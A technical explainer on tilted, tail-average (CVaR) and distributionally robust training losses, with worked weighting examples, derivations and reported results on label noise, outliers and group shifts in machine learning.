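# Tilted and worst-case training losses under outliers, label noise and distribution shift

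## Average loss, outliers and shifts between groups

Tilted and worst-case losses are training objectives for machine-learning models that replace the usual objective, the average of a model's errors over its training examples. They belong to a family of risk-sensitive objectives, which depend on the spread or tail of the errors as well as the average. Some of these objectives give more weight to the examples a model handles worst, and others give them less. Researchers have tried both kinds on data with wrong labels, on data in which a few errors are enormous, and on models used for a different mix of people or situations from the one they were trained on.

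### Loss and average loss

A loss is a number that scores one prediction, with larger numbers for worse predictions. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. Developers usually train classifiers on a smoother loss that also grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, then report accuracy. For models that predict a quantity, squared error is a common loss.

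The training distribution is the source of the examples used to fit the model, and the test distribution is the source of the cases the model meets in use. A developer would like to make the expected loss under the test distribution small. Statisticians call this quantity the risk, and nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the test distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts a stand-in in its place and minimises

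(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th of n training examples.

Using average training loss as a stand-in for test loss relies on the assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test cases. Holland and Tanabe (2021) state this assumption at the start of their survey, *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*. If the two distributions were unrelated, training could not help at all. The survey's main point is that even when the assumption holds, the mean is only one property of a model's losses. A developer could just as well aim for a low median, a small variance or a tolerable loss on the worst 5% of cases, so using the mean is a choice, though usually a tacit one.

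Averaging can hide failure on a small group. One standard task is to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), non-blond women make up 44% of the data, blond women 14%, non-blond men 41% and blond men 1%. A classifier that labels every blond man as non-blond and everyone else correctly has an average accuracy of 99%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

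Correcting such a model does little to lower the average that ERM minimises. Each group counts in proportion to its share of the data, so halving the error on blond men lowers the average error by half a percentage point. If the same change raises the error on everyone else by more than about half a point, the average gets worse, so minimising it rules the change out.

Gaps on real data can be nearly as large. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model with ERM to recognise toxic online comments. It reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this pattern representation disparity in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their leading example is a speech recogniser with high overall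 accuracy that fails on minority accents.

They also showed that the gap can reinforce itself. In their simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar, high accuracy, and users left the service in proportion to the errors they suffered. One group became slightly smaller by chance, retraining with ERM then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. Under the simulation's assumed rule for when users leave, a group can almost disappear even if it did not start as a minority.

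### Outliers, heavy tails and changed proportions

Three different troubles can make the average a poor guide, and they call for different remedies.

An outlier is a training example that does not come from the distribution the model is meant for. It may be a faulty sensor reading, a planted record or a typing error. In the standard description, due to the statistician Peter Huber, the training distribution is (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the true distribution, H is an arbitrary other distribution, and ε, the contamination fraction, is the share of the data that comes from H. In a harsher version, an adversary looks at the finished sample and then replaces points of its choice.

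The plain average does not protect against outliers or shifts between groups. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, note that its breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad, is 1/n, so one bad point in a sample of n is enough. More data usually doesn't help, because the number of bad points grows with the sample.

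Label noise, such as a genuine photograph with the wrong label, is the most common case in classification. Researchers mostly study symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance of flipping to another class. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder kind, in which the wrong labels occur only within certain groups, such as the minorities.

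Heavy-tailed losses look like outliers on a plot, but every point is valid. Holland and Tanabe retell an old coin game that illustrates this if its payout is treated as a loss. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and loses 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The loss is 2 in half of all plays and 1,024 in about one in a thousand, and the expected loss is infinite. Practical cases are usually milder, with a finite mean and some infinite higher moment. Discarding the largest losses would remove cases that will occur when the model is used. The mean is hard to estimate, however, because one extreme value too many or too few makes a sample's average misleading. More data helps, though it can do so slowly.

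Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups in the data but not the examples or labels within each group. Koh and colleagues write the training and test distributions as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. Suppose the hair classifier above is tested on a collection in which half the pictures show blond men. Its accuracy falls from 99% to 50%, although neither the model nor any group has changed. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a natural measure, because accuracy on any mixture of the groups can't be lower.

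*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) distinguishes three forms of imbalance: class imbalance, where some labels are rarer than others; attribute imbalance, where examples with some property are rare; and spurious correlation, where an irrelevant property happens to predict the label. Waterbirds, a widely used test set, is built on a spurious correlation. Most of its waterbirds appear against water and most of its landbirds against land, so a model can score well by relying on the background but fail on a waterbird in a forest. *Change is Hard* (2023) observes that real datasets often mix several of these forms.

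### New inputs are a different problem

A model may also be given inputs of a kind absent from its training data. Hospitals differ in how they prepare and scan tissue, and wildlife cameras differ in the scenes they photograph. Koh and colleagues call this setting domain generalisation and distinguish it from subpopulation shift. Their tumour detector scored 93.2% on held-out tissue images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on images from another hospital. The two scores come from different sets of images, so some of the gap may arise because the other hospital's images are harder.

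The distinction matters because risk-sensitive objectives mostly work by reweighting the training examples. This is true of tilting, averages over the worst losses, and the most common forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution in a chosen set (the uncertainty set). In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) define the worst-case distribution so that it can put probability only where the training distribution already does. Giving a slide more weight does not remove the effects of its hospital's stain and scanner from the image.

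The 2020 results of Koh and colleagues fit this reasoning. They tested group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst labelled group.

| Task | What changes in use | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Proportions of groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Tumour slides | New hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras | F1 score averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |

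On the tumour slides, the scores varied by six or seven points from run to run, so the small drop there is within the noise. The gain on the comments and the loss on the photographs are both well outside it. Some real problems combine the two kinds of change. For example, satellite images from later years are new inputs, and a developer may also want good accuracy in each region already covered.

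### Why a large loss is ambiguous

Outliers are often indistinguishable from neglected groups during training, which makes both harder to handle. Suppose a model must predict the same number for everyone, with squared error as the loss. Of the 100 people in the data, 90 have the value 0 and 10 have the value 10.

| Model's answer | Loss on each of the 90 | Loss on each of the 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
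| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the ten values are typing errors, the right answer is 0, and the errors have pulled the ERM estimate away from it. If they belong to a real group that the model also has to serve, 5 protects the worse-off group but nearly triples the average loss. The numbers are the same in both cases, so only knowledge from outside the table can show which is true.

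Zhai and colleagues encountered this ambiguity on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They compared ERM with two worst-case objectives on the original 5,049 training records. Both objectives did worse than ERM, on average and for the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 records in five rounds, each time training a model with ERM and deleting the 200 records with the largest losses. On the remaining 4,049 records, the worst-case objectives became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM did only slightly worse, while the worst-case objectives did much worse.

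The results with flipped labels are stronger evidence than those with deleted examples, because the researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong. Deleting the examples that ERM fits worst may remove members of small groups along with the errors, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee a clean split between the two.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains why training a model to disregard wrong labels does not solve the problem. Several methods for protecting unknown minorities train a preliminary model, collect the examples it misclassifies, and retrain with emphasis on those. If the preliminary model resists label noise, it predicts the true class of a mislabelled picture, which then counts as misclassified because the prediction differs from the recorded label. In the experiment,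 real minority examples were still collected at every noise level, but as noise rose, mislabelled majority examples greatly outnumbered them, and worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

Jo and colleagues (2026) argue that the main weakness of methods that select examples by their loss is the assumption that a large loss marks an informative example. They consider this assumption unreliable even on clean data, because which examples have large losses depends on the particular model and how its training went. Label noise makes the weakness severe, because the methods then select mislabelled examples along with useful ones.

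### Two meanings of "robust"

Both responses to a large loss are called robustness. In robust statistics, an estimate is robust if a few bad points cannot move it far, which means giving large losses less weight. In DRO, a model is robust if it still performs tolerably under an unfavourable change in the distribution, which means giving large losses more weight. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (2024) calls the relationship between the two "roughly converse". Terms also vary between authors. In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2023), Li, Beirami and colleagues call it robustness when they suppress outliers and fairness when they magnify them, using one formula with a parameter that can be positive or negative.

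Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by timing. In robust statistics, the data are corrupted before the statistician acts, so it makes sense to look for a plausible correction of the data under which some model fits well. This means minimizing the loss over both models and distributions. In DRO, the data are sound but the distribution changes after the model is fixed, so the developer chooses the model whose maximum loss over the uncertainty set is smallest. One optimistic correction rule that they cite returns the median when used to estimate a mean. In the table above, the median is 0, while the estimate that guards against a population made up entirely of either group is 5.

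Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, trace the conflict between DRO and robust statistics to how little DRO usually assumes. If the true distribution could be anything, there is no basis for calling a distant point artificial, and a cautious method has to account for it. Statisticians who discard outliers have already made an assumption about the clean data, for example that they follow a bell curve. The two schools therefore disagree mainly about what they can justifiably assume before looking at the data.

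### Where the methods came from

The two meanings have separate histories. George Box introduced the word "robustness" into statistics in 1953, and John Tukey showed how small departures from the textbook assumptions could upset standard procedures. In 1964 Huber introduced the contamination model and a loss that is quadratic for small errors but linear for large ones, which limits the influence of a distant point. Interest in large losses for their own sake grew among people who make decisions under uncertainty. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought exponential tilting into sequential decision-making in 1972, an early step in what became risk-sensitive control. In finance, Harry Markowitz had already judged portfolios by their variance as well as their mean return. Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed axioms for risk measures in 1999, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average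 loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, became a standard tool. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the roots of DRO to statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine learning inherited the expected loss from Abraham Wald's decision theory of 1939 and Vladimir Vapnik's theory of learning, and for decades researchers used few other criteria. Holland and Tanabe date the clear turn towards other properties of the loss to roughly the five years before their 2021 survey. In 2023, Li and colleagues still described tilting as little used in the field.

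## How tilted, tail-average and worst-case losses weight each example

Most models learn by gradient descent. At each step, a program computes the gradient of the training objective, meaning its slope with respect to every parameter of the model, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. Under ERM the gradient is the plain average of the gradients of the separate losses, so each of n examples has weight 1/n. Tilted risk, CVaR and DRO replace it with a weighted average,

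w₁∇ℓ₁ + w₂∇ℓ₂ + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ,

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the i-th loss, and the weights wᵢ are never negative and sum to 1. The objectives differ in the rule that turns losses into weights.

Five examples with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.6 are enough to compare the weighting rules. The mean loss is 1.0, and ERM gives each example 20% of the weight. The example with a loss of 3.6 could be a mislabelled picture or the only member of a neglected group.

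### Tilted risk

The tilted risk with tilt t is

R(t) = (1/t) log[(exp(tℓ₁) + exp(tℓ₂) + … + exp(tℓₙ)) / n],

where log is the natural logarithm. At t = 1, the exponentials of the five losses are 1.22, 1.22, 1.49, 1.82 and 36.60. Their average is 8.47, and the logarithm of that is 2.14. At t = −1 the exponentials are 0.82, 0.82, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.03, and the tilted risk comes to 0.55.

The weights follow from the chain rule. The derivative of exp(tℓᵢ) is t exp(tℓᵢ)∇ℓᵢ, and the derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument. The factor t cancels against the 1/t in front, which leaves

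wᵢ = exp(tℓᵢ) / (exp(tℓ₁) + … + exp(tℓₙ)).

At t = 1 the last example therefore carries 36.60/42.35, or 86%, of the weight. At t = −1 it carries 1%, and each example with loss 0.2 carries 28%.

The ratio between two examples' weights depends only on t times the difference between their losses. Adding a constant to every loss therefore leaves the weights unchanged. Multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying t by ten, so a tilt of 1 can be mild for one loss function and extreme for another.

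As t grows, the largest exponential dominates the sum, and R(t) approaches the maximum loss minus log(n)/t. For the five losses, R(t) is 3.28 at t = 5 and 3.44 at t = 10, approaching the maximum loss of 3.6. As t falls towards minus infinity, R(t) approaches the minimum loss, 0.2. As t approaches 0, it approaches the mean loss.

These values are for fixed losses, but training changes the losses. If training lowered the largest loss from 3.6 to 1.6 and left the others unchanged, its weight at t = 1 would drop from 86% to 46%. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* that, for a class of models that includes linear regression with squared error, increasing t from zero never raises the trained model's largest loss or the variance of its losses. For these models, it also never lowers the average loss.

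A Taylor expansion explains the link with variance. For small t, exp(tℓ) is about 1 + tℓ + t²ℓ²/2, and log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. Putting these into the definition and dropping higher powers of t gives

R(t) ≈ mean + (t/2) × variance.

The variance of the five losses is 1.712. At t = 0.1 the approximation is 1.086 and the exact value is 1.091. At t = 1 the approximation is 1.86 and the exact value is 2.14. At t = −1 the approximation fails, giving 0.14, which is below the smallest loss. The errors come from the skew of the losses, which the variance does not capture. When losses follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact at every t. *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) uses this fact to test an estimator on a normal loss with mean 1 and variance 4, whose tilted risk is exactly 2 at t = 0.5. For a heavy-tailed loss, the tilted risk of the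 whole population is infinite at every positive t, although any finite sample gives a finite number.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level α averages the worst fraction α of the losses. With α = 0.4 it averages the worst two of the five, 0.6 and 3.6, and equals 2.1. With α = 0.2 it equals the largest loss, 3.6. If αn is not a whole number, the example on the boundary gets partial weight, so α = 0.3 covers one and a half examples and gives (3.6 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5 = 2.6. Some papers call this quantity CVaR at level 1 − α.

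R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that avoids sorting the losses:

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + (1/(αn)) × [max(ℓ₁ − η, 0) + … + max(ℓₙ − η, 0)] }.

The number η is a threshold, and only losses above it enter the sum. At α = 0.4 the expression in braces is 2.2 for η = 0.2, 2.1 for any η between 0.4 and 0.6, and 2.3 for η = 1. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of losses above η, divided by α. The two changes balance when the share above η is α. The best η is therefore the cut-off of the worst fraction, which finance calls the value-at-risk, and the expression there equals the tail average. A program can treat η as one more parameter and train it along with the model.

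With η at its best value, an example above the threshold has weight 1/(αn), and an example below it has weight zero. At α = 0.4, the examples with losses 0.6 and 3.6 each get 50% of the weight, although one loss is six times the other. The other three examples have no effect on that training step.

### Worst cases within a divergence ball

DRO minimises the largest value that q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ can take when the weights q range over an uncertainty set. A common choice is a divergence ball, which contains all weightings whose distance from equal weights, by some measure, is at most a radius ρ. Two measures are standard:

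- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: q₁ log(nq₁) + … + qₙ log(nqₙ)
- chi-squared divergence: [(nq₁ − 1)² + … + (nqₙ − 1)²] / (2n)

Both are zero for equal weights. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the gradient can be computed by finding the worst weights q for the current model and using them as the weights wᵢ. The calculation can ignore how q changes with the model, because q already maximises the weighted loss and a tiny change to it has no first-order effect.

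CVaR is also a worst-case average loss over an uncertainty set of weightings. The set contains every weighting that gives no example more than 1/(αn), and the worst one puts as much weight on the largest losses as that limit allows.

For a chi-squared ball, the worst weights are proportional to max(ℓᵢ − η, 0), where η depends on the radius. Weight grows in a straight line with the loss, and examples below η drop out. While the ball is small enough that none drops out, the worst-case loss has a simple form. Write the weights as (1 + b(ℓᵢ − mean))/n. They raise the weighted loss above the mean by b × variance, at a divergence of b² × variance/2. Setting the divergence equal to ρ gives

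worst-case loss = mean + √(2ρ × variance).

For a KL ball of radius ρ, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(tℓᵢ), as in tilted risk, with t set so that the divergence equals ρ. Tilted risk keeps t constant, but a fixed radius makes t change during training. If training pulls the losses closer together, reaching the same divergence requires a larger t.

To compare the shapes, we make each ball just large enough to contain every weighting that CVaR allows at α = 0.4. This requires a chi-squared radius of 0.75 and a KL radius of log 2.5 (about 0.92).

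| Objective | Weight on each 0.2 | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 0.6 | Weight on 3.6 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted risk, t = −1 | 28% | 23% | 19% | 1% | 0.55 |
| ERM | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.10 |
| Tilted risk, t = 1 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 86% | 2.14 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.75 | 5% | 9% | 13% | 69% | 2.60 |
| KL ball, radius 0.92 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 83% | 3.05 |
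| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.60 |

(Weights may not sum to 100% because of rounding.)

Any group that makes up at least 40% of the data has an average loss of at most 2.10, the CVaR value, so the two larger ball values are also upper bounds. Zhai and colleagues rely on bounds of this kind to protect groups whose labels are missing. CVaR gives the tightest of the three bounds because both balls also contain weightings that no group of that size could produce. However, CVaR gives a loss just above the threshold as much weight as the largest loss in the data.

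### Why positive tilt is worst-case training with a penalty

Tilted risk with positive t is itself a form of DRO. In place of a hard limit on the divergence, subtract a charge for it:

R(t) = the maximum over q of { q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ − (1/t) × KL divergence of q }.

At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to the qᵢ all equal the same constant, because the weights must sum to 1. This gives ℓᵢ − (1/t) log(nqᵢ) = constant, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(tℓᵢ). Since the weights sum to 1, the constant in this equation is R(t). Averaging the equation over i with weights qᵢ turns its left side into the expression in braces, so the maximum is R(t).

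At t = 1, the weights in the table give a weighted loss of 3.162 and a divergence of 1.025. The difference, 2.137, is the tilted risk before rounding. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, call the identity the Gibbs variational principle and trace it to J. Willard Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics. The identity multiplies the divergence by 1/t, so a larger t reduces the penalty for departing from equal weights.

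Penalizing chi-squared divergence with the same coefficient, 1/t, gives a loss closely related to tilted risk. Levy and colleagues show that if the penalty is large enough to keep every weight positive, the result is exactly mean + (t/2) × variance, which only approximates tilted risk. For the five losses at t = 1, it equals 1.86, and the weights are 4%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 72%, in proportion to the losses. The two penalties give nearly the same result when t is small but differ on extreme losses, where exponential weights grow much faster than linear ones.

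### Negative tilt as the optimistic counterpart

When t is negative, the same identity applied to −ℓᵢ turns the maximum into a minimum:

R(t) = the minimum over q of { q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ + (1/|t|) × KL divergence of q }.

When t is negative, the weights minimise the weighted loss plus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. At t = −1, the weighted loss is 0.355 and the penalty is 0.195, for a total of 0.550. Training minimises this total over both the model and the weights, which is the optimistic approach that Blanchet and colleagues associate with robust statistics.

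Suppose an outlier has the largest loss, and that loss rises from 3.6 to 36. The mean goes from 1.0 to 7.48, and the tilted risk at t = 1 goes from 2.14 to 34.4. At t = −1 the tilted risk goes only from 0.550 to 0.560, and no further increase in that loss could raise it noticeably. If the example is genuine rather than an error, training at t = −1 still does almost nothing to make the model fit it.

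Some objectives discard the largest losses as outliers and then emphasize the largest of those that remain. DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, assumes that a share ε of the training data consists of outliers. It removes the share ε with the largest losses, because this lowers the worst-case loss the most, and then applies DRO to the rest. With ε = 0.2, it would drop the loss of 3.6, and CVaR at α = 0.5 on the remaining four losses would be the average of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5.

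### Weighting groups

Group DRO requires a group label for each example. It minimises the largest value of q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ, where L_g is the average loss in group g and the weights q₁, …, qₘ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest average loss, so the objective equals that group's loss. Each example in group g has weight q_g divided by the number of examples in the group.

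An example's own loss therefore affects its weight only through its group's average. If group A contains the losses 0.2 and 3.6, and group B the losses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the group averages are 1.9 and 0.4, so group A gets all the weight. Each example in A gets 50%, including the one the model already fits well, while the example in B with loss 0.6 gets nothing.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, outlines the procedure as a loop: compute every group's loss, pick the largest, update the model on that group alone, and repeat. The algorithm that researchers actually use, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), avoids abrupt switches between groups:

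1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(s × loss), where s is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose groups A and B start at 50% each, s is 0.1, and the program draws the loss of 3.6 from group A. Group A's weight then rises to 59%. Because the factors multiply over time, each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of s times the sum of the losses drawn from it so far. The rule resembles tilting, but it uses losses from the whole history of training, while tilted risk uses current losses. For convex losses, the error of the averaged solution shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of steps.

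Li and colleagues offer a smooth alternative that tilts the group averages. With t = 1 and the groups above, A receives 75% of the weight and B receives 25%. Raising t moves the objective towards group DRO. They also allow a second tilt inside each group. If it has the opposite sign, training can give more weight to a group with a high average loss while giving less weight to the highest losses within that group.

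### Convexity and step size

An objective is convex if it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Gradient descent on a convex objective cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The losses of linear and logistic regression are convex in the model's parameters, while those of neural networks generally are not. CVaR, divergence-ball DRO and group DRO preserve convexity, because each is a maximum over weighted averages of the losses.

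Li and colleagues show that the curvature of tilted risk equals the weighted average of the losses' curvatures plus t times the weighted variance of their gradients. The second term adds to the curvature when t is positive and subtracts from it when t is negative.

Convexity can fail when t is negative, as in the earlier problem of predicting one number for 90 people with value 0 and 10 people with value 10. At the answer 5, the curvature is 2 under ERM, 38 at t = 1 and −34 at t = −1. The tilted risk at t = −1 is about 0.11 at the answer 0, rises to 25 at the answer 5, and falls to 2.30 at the answer 10, so gradient descent that starts at 8 ends at the worse minimum near 10. To avoid this, Li and colleagues start from the ERM solution and lower t gradually. Here the ERM answer is 1, which leads to the minimum near 0. The approach worked in their experiments, but they have not proved that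 it always reaches the best solution.

Positive tilt instead slows gradient descent when t is large. The maximum curvature of the tilted risk grows in proportion to t, so the gradient can change more quickly and steps must be correspondingly shorter to avoid overshooting. Negative tilt does not cause this slowdown. CVaR is not smooth at all, because an example's weight jumps from zero to 1/(αn) when its loss crosses the threshold.

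In practice, tilting seems to slow training moderately. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that their solvers took at most two to three times as long as ERM in all of their case studies. Their worst-case bound for training on random samples of the data grows exponentially with t, but in an experiment on compressing credit records, convergence slowed much more gradually as t increased.

### Small batches pull the objective towards the average

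Large datasets add a further difficulty. Programs usually estimate each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. For ERM the estimate is right on average. For tilted risk it isn't, because the weight of an example depends on the losses of all the others. Averaging the tilted risk at t = 1 over all possible minibatches of the five losses gives:

| Examples per minibatch | Average tilted risk |
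|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.93 |
| 5 (all the data) | 2.14 |

A minibatch without the loss of 3.6 puts the most weight on 0.6 or 0.4 instead. Levy and colleagues prove that minibatches never overestimate CVaR or a divergence-based worst case on average. Each of these objectives is a minimum over a threshold such as η, and choosing the best threshold separately for each minibatch can lower the average but not raise it. With negative tilt, minibatches overestimate the objective on average. Batches of one example again average 1.00, while the true value is 0.55. With either sign of tilt, small batches make the objective behave more like ERM than it would on the full dataset at the same t.

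The error from using minibatches depends on the objective and the data. If losses lie between 0 and B, the error for CVaR is at most of order B/√(αk) with k examples per minibatch, so a small α requires a large minibatch. For the chi-squared penalty, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/k. In their 2020 experiments with linear classifiers of digits and photographs, Levy and colleagues found the error negligible even with 10 examples per minibatch, but very small batches were slow for other reasons. On the photographs, training with the chi-squared penalty took 850 minutes to come within 2% of the best loss with batches of 10, 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000, and 380 minutes with the full dataset at every step.

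Gladin and colleagues found that small batches worked less well with the exponential weights of the KL penalty. They predicted California house prices using squared error, which has no upper limit. Minibatch weights did about as well as their own method with batches of 1,000, but usually worse with batches of 10 or 100. Small-batch error that is harmless under linear weights may do harm under exponential ones, though the two studies also differ in their data and models.

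One remedy, used by Li and colleagues, is to keep a running estimate of R(t), update it with each minibatch, and weight an example by exp(t(ℓᵢ − estimate)). A large loss then gets a large weight even if the other examples in its minibatch have similar losses. The estimate lags behind as the model changes, but the method needs little more time or memory than ordinary minibatch training.

### Online tilted risk

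The problem is worst when data arrive one example at a time. For a single example, (1/t) log exp(tℓ) is simply ℓ, so the tilt disappears and training reduces to ERM. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) restores the tilt by dropping the logarithm. The loss for one example is then (1/t) exp(tℓ), and its gradient is exp(tℓ)∇ℓ.

On a fixed dataset, the average of the new loss increases with the tilted risk, so the same model minimises both. Because it is an ordinary average, single examples and minibatches estimate it without bias. However, the weights are no longer normalised to sum to 1. At t = 1, the multipliers for the five losses range from 1.2 to 36.6, so one example can move the model about thirty times as far as another with a similar gradient. At t = −1, they range from 0.82 down to 0.03, and every step is shorter than under ERM.

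Yıldırım and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. In the first task, 90% of the points lay near one line and 10% near a parallel line four units higher. With t = −0.5 the model settled close to the main line within a few hundred updates, while ERM kept oscillating. With t = 0.5 the fitted line lay between the two groups, and the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, had to be a hundred times smaller. In the second task, the model had to detect a rare class that made up 10% of the data. With t = 0.2 it caught more of the rare cases but also raised more false alarms, and with t = −0.2 it missed about half of the rare cases. These results confirm that the sign of t has the intended effect. They are weaker evidence about speed or accuracy on real data, since both problems were very simple and the researchers chose separate learning rates for the tilted and untilted runs.

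The exponential can also exceed the largest number a computer can store. Gladin and colleagues calculate, for an equivalent formula, that at t = 100 this happens at a loss of 7.1 in double precision and 0.89 in single precision. When the logarithm is present, a program can avoid the problem by subtracting the largest loss before taking exponentials, but that loss isn't available when examples arrive one at a time from a stream.

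Gladin and colleagues propose a compromise that limits every weight to a chosen multiple of 1/n. Weights well below the limit grow almost exponentially with the loss, then level off as they approach it. If the limit is twice the equal weight, the example with loss 3.6 gets 38% at t = 1 instead of 86%. A very high limit recovers tilted risk, and a suitable choice of limit and tilt approaches CVaR, which also caps the weights. With the limit and a threshold like η, the gradient from a single example is an unbiased estimate of the modified objective's gradient.

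They compared this method with a version without the logarithm, using a related tilted objective on handwritten digits, a quarter of them mislabelled. In one typical setting, that version diverged at a learning rate of 0.001 and needed 0.0001, while theirs was stable at 0.01. After 20 passes through the data, their method had reduced the objective to about 0.50, compared with 0.81 for the other version. These figures measure how well each method minimised a worst-case loss, and a lower value does not necessarily mean a more accurate classifier.

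## Label noise and outliers: giving large losses less weight

Negative tilt gives an example less weight as its loss grows. Using it against wrong labels and outliers assumes that corrupted examples have larger losses than sound ones, that the model learns the pattern in the sound data before it fits the errors, and that it can do without the examples that lose weight. This order of learning matters because an untrained model's losses contain no information about which labels are wrong. Wrongly labelled examples have distinctly larger losses only after the model has learned some of the clean pattern, and the tilt must then reduce their weight before the model fits them too.

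### Regression with random targets

All three assumptions are plausible when the errors are random and the model is too simple to fit them. Li and colleagues tested such a case in 2020, using a linear model to predict the biological activity of 4,085 chemical compounds from 411 features each. They replaced 20%, 40% or 80% of the targets with random numbers and measured the root-mean-square error on clean test data.

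| Training objective | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (ERM) | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Absolute error | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted squared error, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Squared error, clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The last row is a reference point, since training this way requires knowing which targets are wrong. At 80% corruption, tilting removed about five-sixths of the excess error of ERM. It could do so because no linear rule fits many of the random targets, while the clean targets all lie near one rule. A model with 411 features also cannot fit about 2,600 random targets, so their losses stay large throughout training. In the last row, a fifth of the data gave nearly the same error as four-fifths, which supports the assumption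 that the model can do without the discarded examples.

The other losses differ from tilting in how strongly a distant point pulls on the model. Let r be the absolute difference between prediction and target. The pull is the slope of the loss with respect to r, and tilting multiplies that slope by the example's weight. The pull is proportional to r for squared error and to r × exp(tr²) for tilted squared error. The table scales each row so that the pull at r = 0.5 is 1.

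| Loss | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trimming, cut-off at r = 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted squared error, t = −2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0 |

Absolute error and Huber loss cap an outlier's pull on the fit, but they don't reduce it as the error grows. If most of the examples are outliers, their combined pull can still exceed that of the clean ones, which is probably why neither loss beat ERM at 80% corruption. Trimming drops the examples with the largest losses, but someone has to decide how many. Consistent robust regression has the same drawback, and Li and colleagues gave it a different preset number of corrupted targets at each noise level. Tilting needs a value of t instead, but the choice hardly mattered on this dataset, as the error changed by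 only 0.08 on average across the values they tried.

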